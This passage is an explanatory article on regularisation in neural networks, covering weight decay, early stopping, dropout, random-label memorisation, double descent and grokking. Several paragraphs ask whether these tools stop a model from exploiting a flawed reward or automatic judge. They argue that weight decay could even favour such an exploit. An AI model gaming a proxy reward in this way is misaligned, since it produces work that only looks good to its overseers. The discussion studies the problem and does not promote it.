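# Regularisation in large neural networks: how it shapes training and whether it limits the exploitation of proxy objectives

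## What regularisation is and what it guards against

Regularisation is any change to training that steers it away from solutions that score well on the training objective but badly on what that objective is meant to measure. The oldest case is a model that does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. A more recent case is a language model that gets high scores from an automatic judge through behaviour its designers did not intend. Engineers use some of the same tools for both problems, though most were developed for the older one.

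A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The space of all possible settings is parameter space, and each point in it is one network. Training starts at some point, often a random one, and moves towards settings with a lower training loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, and moves the weights $w$ a little way in the opposite direction:

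$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. When training large networks, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the full training set.

The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data from the same source. A network overfits when its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new data stalls or rises. The *Generalization* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exams. If the new exam reuses old questions, she scores 100% and beats a classmate who has learned only the patterns and scores 90%, but she may be unable to answer new questions.

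When a model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights can fit the training data exactly. Some of these settings are useless on new data. A linear model with enough weights can fit every training example and still give random answers on a whole second set. Zero training loss is therefore not enough to identify a good model, and something else determines which solution training reaches. A regulariser is a penalty, constraint, source of noise or stopping rule that changes which solution that is. Regularisation is explicit when someone adds it on purpose, and implicit when the optimiser or architecture already leads training to some solutions rather than others. For example, gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss contains no term for their size.

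Definitions of regularisation differ in breadth. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, define it as any modification meant to reduce a model's error on new data but not its training error. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, find this slightly too narrow, because some accepted regularisers also lower the training error, as weight decay did in the image classifier AlexNet. They include any supplementary technique meant to improve results on the test set. Both definitions take the measure of success as given, so neither covers the problem of a model that has no generalisation gap because it performs as well on new data as on its training data, but by a measure that is itself wrong.

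### The standard tools

- An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, times a chosen strength, to the loss. A large weight then lowers the total only if it improves the fit enough to cover its cost.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent this is the L2 penalty in another form; under the adaptive optimisers common in language-model training the two differ, which is the reason for the variant called AdamW.
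- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one unit being present.
- Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually when the loss on a held-out validation set has not improved for some time.
- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as an image shifted by a few pixels, with the same label. The alteration has to leave the label true: a mirrored "b" is a "d".
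- Label smoothing softens the targets of a classifier. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class drops from 1 to 0.91 and the others rise from 0 to 0.01. With hard targets the usual classifier can never reach a probability of exactly 1, so its weights can keep growing indefinitely.
- Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient before the step, so that one unusual batch cannot throw the weights far.

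Kukačka and colleagues sort regularisation methods by where they enter the training procedure: the data, the architecture, the error term, the penalty term or the optimiser. Sorting them by what they act on is more useful for understanding what they can prevent.

L2 penalties and weight decay keep the weights small. Early stopping does so indirectly, because weights that start small cannot grow much in a short training run. Gradient clipping belongs with these methods only loosely, since it limits the size of each update but not where the weights end up.

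Other methods favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect it, over sharp ones, where such changes raise it steeply. Researchers often measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. One way to favour flat regions is to add a little random noise to the weights during training. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for small noise, this amounts to a penalty on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The penalty affects the solution only in models where this sensitivity depends on the values of the weights. In linear regression it does not, so the penalty is constant and the noise has no effect on the solution.

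A regulariser can also act on the model's outputs. Label smoothing discourages extreme probabilities, and data augmentation encourages similar outputs for an image and its shifted copy. In reinforcement learning for language models, a KL penalty discourages the model's output probabilities from drifting from those of an earlier model. Dropout is harder to classify because it injects noise inside the network but can also be viewed as an implicit L2 penalty, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington.

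The sorting matters because limiting a network's weights is not the same as limiting its behaviour. If a network's units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling all the weights leading into one unit and halving all the weights leading out of it changes the weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same. Two networks can also have similar weights but give very different outputs. The effect of a given change in the weights depends on its direction, and a model with two weights can show by how much.

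### A regression with two directions

Suppose a linear regression has two uncorrelated inputs. The first varies a lot across the data, with a mean square of 10, and the second hardly varies, with a mean square of 0.1. If the loss is half the mean squared error, these are also the curvatures of the loss along the two weights. Moving 1 unit from the best fit in the steep direction, along the first weight, raises the loss by 5, while moving the same distance in the flat direction, along the second, raises it by 0.05. The mean squared change in the model's predictions is also a hundred times larger in the steep direction, so the data determine the first weight well but barely constrain the second.

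Now add an L2 penalty of strength $\alpha$, written as $\alpha/2$ times the sum of squared weights. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the penalised solution keeps a fraction

$$\frac{h}{h+\alpha}$$

of the unregularised coefficient in a direction with curvature $h$. At strength 1 this is 10/11, or 91%, in the steep direction and 0.1/1.1, or 9%, in the flat one.

Early stopping has no penalty term and arrives at nearly the same place. Gradient descent from zero with learning rate $\eta$ has covered, after $\tau$ steps, a fraction

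$$1-(1-\eta h)^{\tau}$$

of the way to the unregularised coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the remaining distance in the steep direction, and after 20 steps less than a millionth of it is left. In the flat direction each step closes only 0.5% of the remaining distance, so 20 steps reach 9.5%. Getting to 90% would take about 460.

The table compares the two. The variances measure how much each estimated weight would vary from one training sample to another, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, the noise variance divided by the number of examples.

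| | Kept, steep | Kept, flat | Variance, steep | Variance, flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulariser | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 10 |
| L2 penalty, strength 1 | 91% | 9% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 20 steps at rate 0.05 | about 100% | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.091 |

The agreement in the flat direction reflects a general link between early stopping and L2 penalties. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) match a penalty of strength $\lambda$ with a training time of $1/\lambda$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (here 20 × 0.05 = 1). With this matching and infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty). When both methods use their best settings and the error is averaged over possible true weights,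 the factor is at most 1.22. They also prove that the weights at each stopping point exactly solve some penalised problem with a separate penalty for each direction. In the example, stopping after 20 steps is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.95 on the flat direction and about 0.00001 on the steep one, so the steep coefficient is effectively unchanged.

The variance columns show why regularisation is useful. Without it, the estimate of the flat weight is mostly noise unless the data set is large. The penalty cuts the variance of that estimate by a factor of 121 but also biases it, so that on average it is 9% of the true value. The error formulas given by Ali and colleagues imply that the penalty reduces the expected squared error in the flat direction as long as the true weight is smaller than about 1.1 standard errors of the unregularised estimate. Above that, the loss of real signal outweighs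 the reduction in noise. Using either tool therefore means assuming that whatever the data barely determine is mostly noise.

Early stopping and an L2 penalty rest on the same assumption, so using both adds less than one might expect. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports that the U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls and then rises as training goes on, disappears once the loss includes an L2 penalty of the right strength, so training longer is no longer harmful. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) gives conditions under which early stopping still helps when added to an L2 penalty, though the benefit shrinks as the penalty grows.

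The equivalence between early stopping and an L2 penalty depends on starting the weights at zero, and slides for the course Introduction to Machine Learning point out that deep learning almost never does this. The two methods differ most when training begins from an already trained model. Early stopping then keeps the weights near that model, while an L2 penalty in its usual form still pulls them towards zero, and so possibly away from the model.

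### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the one the designers care about. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by maximising a score, the score is called the proxy reward and the quality it is meant to measure is called the true reward. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin reformulated it and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

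The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. Someone who wants a classifier to be accurate on new images cannot train on those images, and cannot train directly for accuracy because it does not change smoothly with the weights. Instead, they train on different images to reduce a smooth loss, which serves as a proxy for accuracy on new ones. At first, training improves both the proxy and the accuracy they want. Eventually it runs out of changes that improve both, and only the proxy keeps improving. Accuracy on new images often then falls, which Sohl-Dickstein calls the strong version of Goodhart's law.

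If overfitting is an instance of the law, remedies for overfitting might work on other instances. He suggests several for society at large, among them a small charge on every email (a penalty), school tests at random times (noise) and press blackouts before elections (early stopping). He also remarks that a penalty need not target the bad behaviour directly, since almost anything that penalises departures from the typical works well. This remark bears most on proxy rewards, because designers can rarely list in advance the ways a model might exploit a reward, and a remedy that did not need such a list would be valuable.

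El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a formal version of the comparison in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and study what happens to $G$ among the options with the highest $M$. In overfitting, $G$ is performance on the whole population and $M$ is performance on the sample. When goal and discrepancy are independent, the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies are. If both follow normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, that correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm. By their rule of thumb for thick tails, a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal overall is unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%. Majka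 and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and construct a case in which a thinner tail makes the goal collapse faster, so the outcome does not depend on tail thickness alone.

The main objection to carrying the remedies over is that the two discrepancies have different causes. Overfitting comes from sampling error, which shrinks with more data. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate on the sample by at most about 0.039 with 1,000 examples and 0.0039 with 100,000, at 95% confidence. A wrongly specified objective stays wrong however much data there is. If human raters favour long answers, a million more ratings would make the estimate of that preference more precise, and a model trained on them would produce long answers more reliably.

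L2 penalties and early stopping suppress the directions that the data barely determine. But a consistent error in the objective can lie in a direction that the data determine well, and in the regression the L2 penalty keeps 91% of such an error and early stopping keeps nearly all of it. A validation set scored by the same flawed rule contains the same error, so it fails as a signal for when to stop training. Making the model much larger, one of Sohl-Dickstein's remedies, reduces overfitting in machine learning, but he calls it a terrible idea to make institutions blindly better at pursuing the wrong goals.

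A reward learned from a finite set of human judgements contains sampling error as well as misplaced preferences, and regularisation could reduce the harm from the sampling error. A regulariser that keeps the model near its starting point could also prevent it from exploiting a wrong objective if doing so requires a large change in behaviour, but it would give little protection if a small change is enough. The size of the change required probably varies between training set-ups and has to be measured experimentally.

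## Networks that memorise: random labels and delayed generalisation

In the two-weight regression, the data barely determined one of the weights. In a network with more than a million weights and 50,000 training images, the data leave most directions in parameter space undetermined. Under classical statistics, such a network should overfit badly, but large image classifiers still generalised well. The usual explanations were that their design limited what they could fit or that their regularisers prevented overfitting. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested both explanations in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the correct label of every training image with a random one.

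### The random-label experiment

They used two standard collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they apply the same small filters at every position in an image). They also trained two plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. All four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. On ImageNet they trained the full-sized Inception V3.

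When labels are random, the label of one image carries no information about the label of another, so a network can reach high training accuracy only by memorising the labels. All four CIFAR10 networks did this with unchanged training settings, and took only a small constant factor longer than they did to learn the true labels. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

The table gives CIFAR10 accuracies in percent. "Crop" means data augmentation by random cropping, and a dash marks a combination missing from the published results. With true labels, training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every run.

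| Network | Test: crop and weight decay | Test: crop only | Test: weight decay only | Test: neither | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small) | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small) | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, 3 hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, 1 hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

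Weight decay changed test accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 percentage points, and cropping added 3 to 4. Architecture mattered far more. With no explicit regulariser, Inception beat the network with one hidden layer by 35 points.

On ImageNet the regularisers did more:

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
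| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy by 13 points, and weight decay alone raised it by 7. Stopping the unregularised run at its peak would have added about 3. But even without any regularisation, the network got 60% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With dropout and weight decay, it still memorised 91% of more than a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

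The result was a problem for theories that bound the generalisation gap by the capacity of the model class, meaning the range of labellings that the class can fit. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best member of the class matches random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over many assignments. A class that can match any assignment has a complexity of 1, and the bound then allows any gap. The networks in the experiment come close to 1. The small Inception network without regularisers also had a gap of 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones. A quantity that depends only on the class is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes, because it doesn't depend on the labels either.

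They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For CIFAR10 that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in these networks.

Regularisers are still useful, as the 18-point difference on ImageNet shows, and weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting the random labels. The experiment does not show what a network does when the labels are real. When only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction, so they were learning the pattern in the real labels while memorising the random ones. Something other than capacity must have led them to learn that pattern.

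### What gradient descent prefers

One candidate is implicit regularisation, such as the way gradient descent started from zero tends to find the smallest exact fit. A linear model with two weights and one training example shows why. Suppose the example has inputs 1 and 2 and the target 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input vector (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along that direction. Starting from zero, they can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. Its squares sum to 5, the smallest sum of any exact fit, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

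With $n$ examples the argument is the same. The weights stay a weighted sum of the training inputs, $w = X^{\top}\alpha$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, the condition for an exact fit,

$$XX^{\top}\alpha = y,$$

has a single solution, and it is the minimum-norm one.

The result depends on the starting point. Gradient descent from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), because (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2) and no step changes that part of the weights. This solution and the minimum-norm solution both have zero training error, but on a new input of (1, 0) they predict 3 and 1 respectively. Which is closer to the correct value depends on the true relationship. If the true weights are (5, 0), the minimum-norm solution is worse.

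This preference can work very well on real data. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation above for the MNIST handwritten digits, using a kernel method (a linear model on a very large set of fixed features). The test error was 1.2%, and adding a penalty did not lower it. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images beforehand, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. So when two models use different features, the one with the smaller norm is not necessarily better, and Zhang and colleagues call minimum norm only a very small piece of the explanation.

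The same preference helps explain double descent, in which error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the observation back to at least 1989. In linear regression with as many weights as examples, there is usually exactly one exact fit, and it has to fit the noise in every label, which often takes very large weights. With more weights there are many exact fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights overall.

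A well-tuned L2 penalty can remove the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues study inputs that vary equally in all directions. In each direction, label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma^2}{(\gamma^2+\lambda)^2}$$

to the expected error, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ measures how much the training inputs happen to vary in that direction. Without a penalty this is $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$, which explodes near the peak because some $\gamma$ are almost zero. With a penalty it cannot exceed $\sigma^2/4\lambda$. They prove that with the best $\lambda$ the expected error never rises as examples are added, and a similar result for adding weights. Tuned penalties also smoothed out the peak in their convolutional networks. There are exceptions: for one data distribution with uneven noise,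 more data can still hurt a regression with the best possible penalty.

### Grokking

Double descent has a counterpart in training time. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tables of arithmetic modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. They gave the network each number as a symbol with no indication of its size, and tested whether it could fill in the missing entries of the table.

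In their best-known run, on division with half the table as training data, the network reached almost perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the missing entries stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so ordinary early stopping would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

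The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On another task, when the training set was about 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay helped more than any other change tested, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, though less than decay towards zero, so a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

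Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. It memorised the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

Its final algorithm turns addition into rotation. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, by its sine and cosine, and combines these through trigonometric identities to get the angle of the sum. It then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

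$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. It does this at five different frequencies $k$ and adds the scores. At the correct answer the five waves all peak together, and elsewhere they tend to cancel. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while deleting all the others reduced it by 70%.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its development during training. One of their measures was the training loss after deleting the five frequencies, which is low when the network relies on memorised answers. By this measure, the network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation algorithm gradually took over on the training pairs, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, the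 remains of the memorised solution disappeared, and the loss on new pairs dropped. Test accuracy jumped only after the algorithm had developed gradually over thousands of passes.

### Why weight decay can favour the general algorithm

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the change from memorisation to generalisation as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, a lookup table and a general algorithm. The explanation below also draws on the account by Nanda and colleagues.

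1. The network memorises first. Storing an answer lowers the loss at once, whereas the parts of the general algorithm are of little use until several of them work together.
2. When every training answer is right, the loss is still above zero. It keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pulls the weights back, and training approaches a balance between the two.
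3. A lookup table needs more weight for every extra example. The general algorithm needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough data, it reaches a given level of confidence with smaller weights.
4. Moving weight from the table to the algorithm therefore lowers the sum of loss and penalty, even though training accuracy is already perfect.
5. On new inputs the table gives confident wrong answers. Test accuracy stays low until the table has become too weak to outvote the algorithm.

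Varma and colleagues tested the explanation in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed sets of answers, one general and one memorised. The simulation reproduced the delayed generalisation. It never generalised when they made the general solution need larger weights than the memorised one, and it generalised without delay when both were equally quick to learn.

Their account also implies a critical training-set size, below which the lookup table needs smaller weights than the general solution. They took a network that had grokked and continued training it on a much smaller set. With weight decay still on, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. Another network, trained on a set near the critical size, generalised late and reached only 83% test accuracy.

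This reversal matters for proxy rewards because weight decay favours whichever mechanism fits the training objective with the least weight. That is the intended mechanism only when the data make the alternatives require more weight. If exploiting a flawed judge takes less weight than doing the task well, then by the same argument weight decay would favour the exploit. The grokking experiments did not test this, since their labels were always correct.

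### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, a detail they give in an appendix. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without some form of regularisation, though dropout could replace weight decay. They suspect that when grokking appears without either, loss spikes caused by the optimiser act as an implicit regulariser.

Later results are just as mixed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network with 12,000 parameters grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1.0. A linear model in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) did not grok without a penalty even after a million passes. By contrast, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites experiments by Golechha on images and film reviews in which networks grokked without decay while their weights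 grew. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced grokking on modular addition while the sum of their squares rose. Nanda and colleagues had tried such a penalty on their transformers without success. Some of these disagreements may come from differences in training length, because a run that did not grok within its budget might have done so later.

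So weight decay is not strictly necessary, but there is better evidence that it sets the length of the delay. In the two-weight example, training from (2, −1) quickly reaches (3, 1), which fits the training example but predicts 3 for the new input. The starting weights (2, −1) remain as a leftover part of (3, 1) that has no effect on the training error. A little weight decay shrinks this part by a fixed fraction per step, and the prediction falls from 3 towards 1 while the training error stays close to zero. If the true weights are (1, 2), this is a simple case of grokking. With a learning rate of 0.001, the leftover part halves about every 700 steps if the decay is 1, and about every 70,000 if it is 0.01.

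*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves the general version of this for linear models and finds that measured delays on modular addition follow the predicted scaling. This is consistent with *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which found that training loss typically stays low at large weight norms while test loss is low only at moderate ones. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its data long before its weight norm is moderate enough for it to generalise. Liu et al. used this to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

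*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of weight decay with ten runs at each strength. No run grokked at 0.001 or 0.01, and every run grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. At 2.0 only three runs grokked, much later, and at 5.0 none did. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the average time to generalise to a sixth, whereas strict inverse proportionality would have cut it to a tenth. After a correction for how far the weights had to shrink, the delay multiplied by the decay should have been constant, but it still fell by about 30%. The rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights therefore explains most of the delay in that range, but not all of it.

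Other recent accounts give weight size a smaller role. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), a network that already gets every training answer right can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs, until rounding errors stop it learning. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by preventing this scaling. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares runs with matched weight norms and concludes that a drop in the entropy of the network's internal representations, rather than a change in norm, comes just before generalisation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) estimates the size of the part of the weights that has no effect on the training outputs, the equivalent of the leftover (2, −1). Early in training, this part was smaller in every run that grokked than in the runs without decay, as the clock account predicts,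 but no single threshold separated success from failure across different learning rules.

Delayed generalisation does not require two competing mechanisms. The model in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) is linear, with no algorithm to discover, and its test accuracy still rises late. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) may give the most careful account of the role of weight decay. It proves for its own model that the delay can occur without weight decay, and that regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy at all.

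### Simplicity without a limit on size

Wilson argues that random labels and double descent were never mysterious, because a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still favour simple fits. He calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can represent. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It returns a straight line when the data points lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method with no layers, reproduces the CIFAR10 result with partly random labels.

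An old theorem makes this precise. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained network, given its architecture. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 8 percentage points, and one that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 26. Random labels for the CIFAR10 training images take about 166,000 bits to store, and a network that has memorised them must contain that information. The bound on its gap therefore exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Unlike the capacity measures, this bound distinguishes between the networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels. Wilson cites a related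 bound that guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights.

"Error" in the theorem means error by whatever measure training used, so the bound offers no protection when that measure is itself wrong.

It is less clear why training finds compressible networks. Wilson doubts that small-batch noise is essential, because full-batch gradient descent generalises nearly as well. Even drawing weights at random until some fit the data gives competitive results. He argues that in large networks, solutions that generalise take up far more of parameter space than those that overfit, partly because they are flat, so almost any search is likely to find one. The architecture also contributes, though not always through fixed rules. Trained vision transformers, for example, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, which have that property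 built in. Wilson accepts that the theorem's guarantee applies only after a network has been trained. He writes that it is still an open question why larger networks should be more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

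## Dropout, from image classifiers to language models

Dropout did not stop Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network from memorising random labels, but it does penalise some ways of fitting the training data more than others. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives the full method and the experiments that support it.

### The algorithm and an example

During training, dropout does the following for every example:

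1. Keep each unit with a set probability $p$, independently of the others, and set the output of the rest to zero.
2. Divide the outputs of the surviving units by $p$, which leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged.
3. Compute the gradient on this thinned network. Weights attached to a dropped unit get no gradient from that example.

After training, the full network runs without rescaling. Srivastava and colleagues usually left the remaining units unscaled during training and multiplied the weights by $p$ afterwards, which has the same effect if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match. They typically kept half of the hidden units and 80% of the inputs. Papers on language models usually give the dropout rate, $1-p$, which is the fraction dropped.

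Suppose three units output 2, 1 and 4, and the next unit weights them by 1, 3 and 0.5. Their contributions are 2, 3 and 2, so the total without dropout is 7. With a keep probability of 0.5, dropout doubles the contribution of each unit it keeps. The total is then 8 if only the second unit is dropped and 6 if only the second is kept. The average over all eight possible selections is 7.

Weights of 10, −16 and 0.75 also give 7, from contributions of 20, −16 and 3. If the target is 7, both sets of weights fit it exactly when every unit is present. But under dropout, the average squared error is 17 for the first set and 665 for the second, because the second set has two large contributions that nearly cancel, and dropping only one of them leaves a large error. Training with dropout therefore favours the first set.

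### Dropout as a penalty

In linear regression, this preference is exactly an L2 penalty with a different strength for each weight. Let $r_i$ be 1 if input $i$ survives and 0 if it does not. The average of $r_i/p$ is 1, so the average prediction is the ordinary one. Its variance is $(1-p)/p$, and because the inputs drop out independently, the variances of their contributions add up. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance:

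$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y-\sum_i \frac{r_i}{p}\,w_i x_i\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(y-\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

Summed over the training set, the last term multiplies each squared weight by $(1-p)/p$ times the sum of squares of its input feature. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 1 when dropout keeps half the inputs and 0.25 when it keeps 80%.

Dropout's penalty on a weight grows with the size of the feature, so it behaves differently from an ordinary L2 penalty in the regression with two directions. An L2 penalty of strength 1 kept 91% of the coefficient in the steep direction and 9% in the flat one. Dropout with keep probability $p$ keeps a fraction $p$ of both, or 50% each at $p = 0.5$. It cuts the variance of the flat weight only by a factor of 4, compared with 121 for the L2 penalty, but it does not shrink a coefficient more because the data barely determine it. Dropout shrinks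 a signal less when several inputs carry it. With ten identical copies of one feature, their combined coefficient keeps 91% of its value at $p = 0.5$. If a consistent error in the labels follows one input and the real signal follows another, dropout at the same keep probability halves the model's response to both.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) extends the result, as a first-order approximation, to a wider family of models that includes logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. In logistic regression, dropout favours rare but useful features. A word that appears in few documents has a small sum of squares, so dropout penalises a large weight on it only lightly.

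For classifiers, dropout acts only approximately like an L2 penalty. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the dropout penalty need not rise steadily as a weight grows and sometimes stays bounded. In a logistic regression with a single input and a keep probability of 0.5, it never exceeds 0.35 however large the weight, whereas an L2 penalty grows without limit. There is no exact formula for deep networks, and explanations of how dropout works in them rely more on experiments.

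### Averaging and co-adaptation

Srivastava and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that dropout approximates averaging over many models. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ subnetworks that share the same weights, and each training example updates one of them. Averaging the predictions of different models usually reduces error, and the full network used after training approximates that average in a single forward pass.

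"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" tested on MNIST how well the full network, with its weights scaled down, approximates the average prediction of its subnetworks. Averaging about 50 sampled subnetworks per test image matched the full network's performance, and averaging more improved on it by less than one standard deviation. The full network therefore behaves much like the average, but this does not establish that averaging is why dropout reduces overfitting.

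The second explanation is that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on particular other units to correct their mistakes. The weights 10 and −16 in the example are a simple case. Srivastava and colleagues compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together. As evidence, they trained two networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reconstruct images of digits. Individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but nothing meaningful in the one trained without it. This is good evidence that dropout changes what units learn, but weak evidence that the change improves generalisation, because the two networks had similar reconstruction errors on test images.

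Another of their experiments counts against a literal reading of the first explanation. They multiplied each unit's output by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1. This removes no units, so there are no subnetworks to average in the original sense, yet test error was lower than with ordinary dropout, at 0.95% versus 1.08% on MNIST and 12.5% versus 12.6% on CIFAR10. The penalty explanation predicts this for linear regression, where only the mean and variance of the noise matter. This explanation is probably the best supported of the three for simple models, though all three may describe the same effect in different terms.

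### The original results

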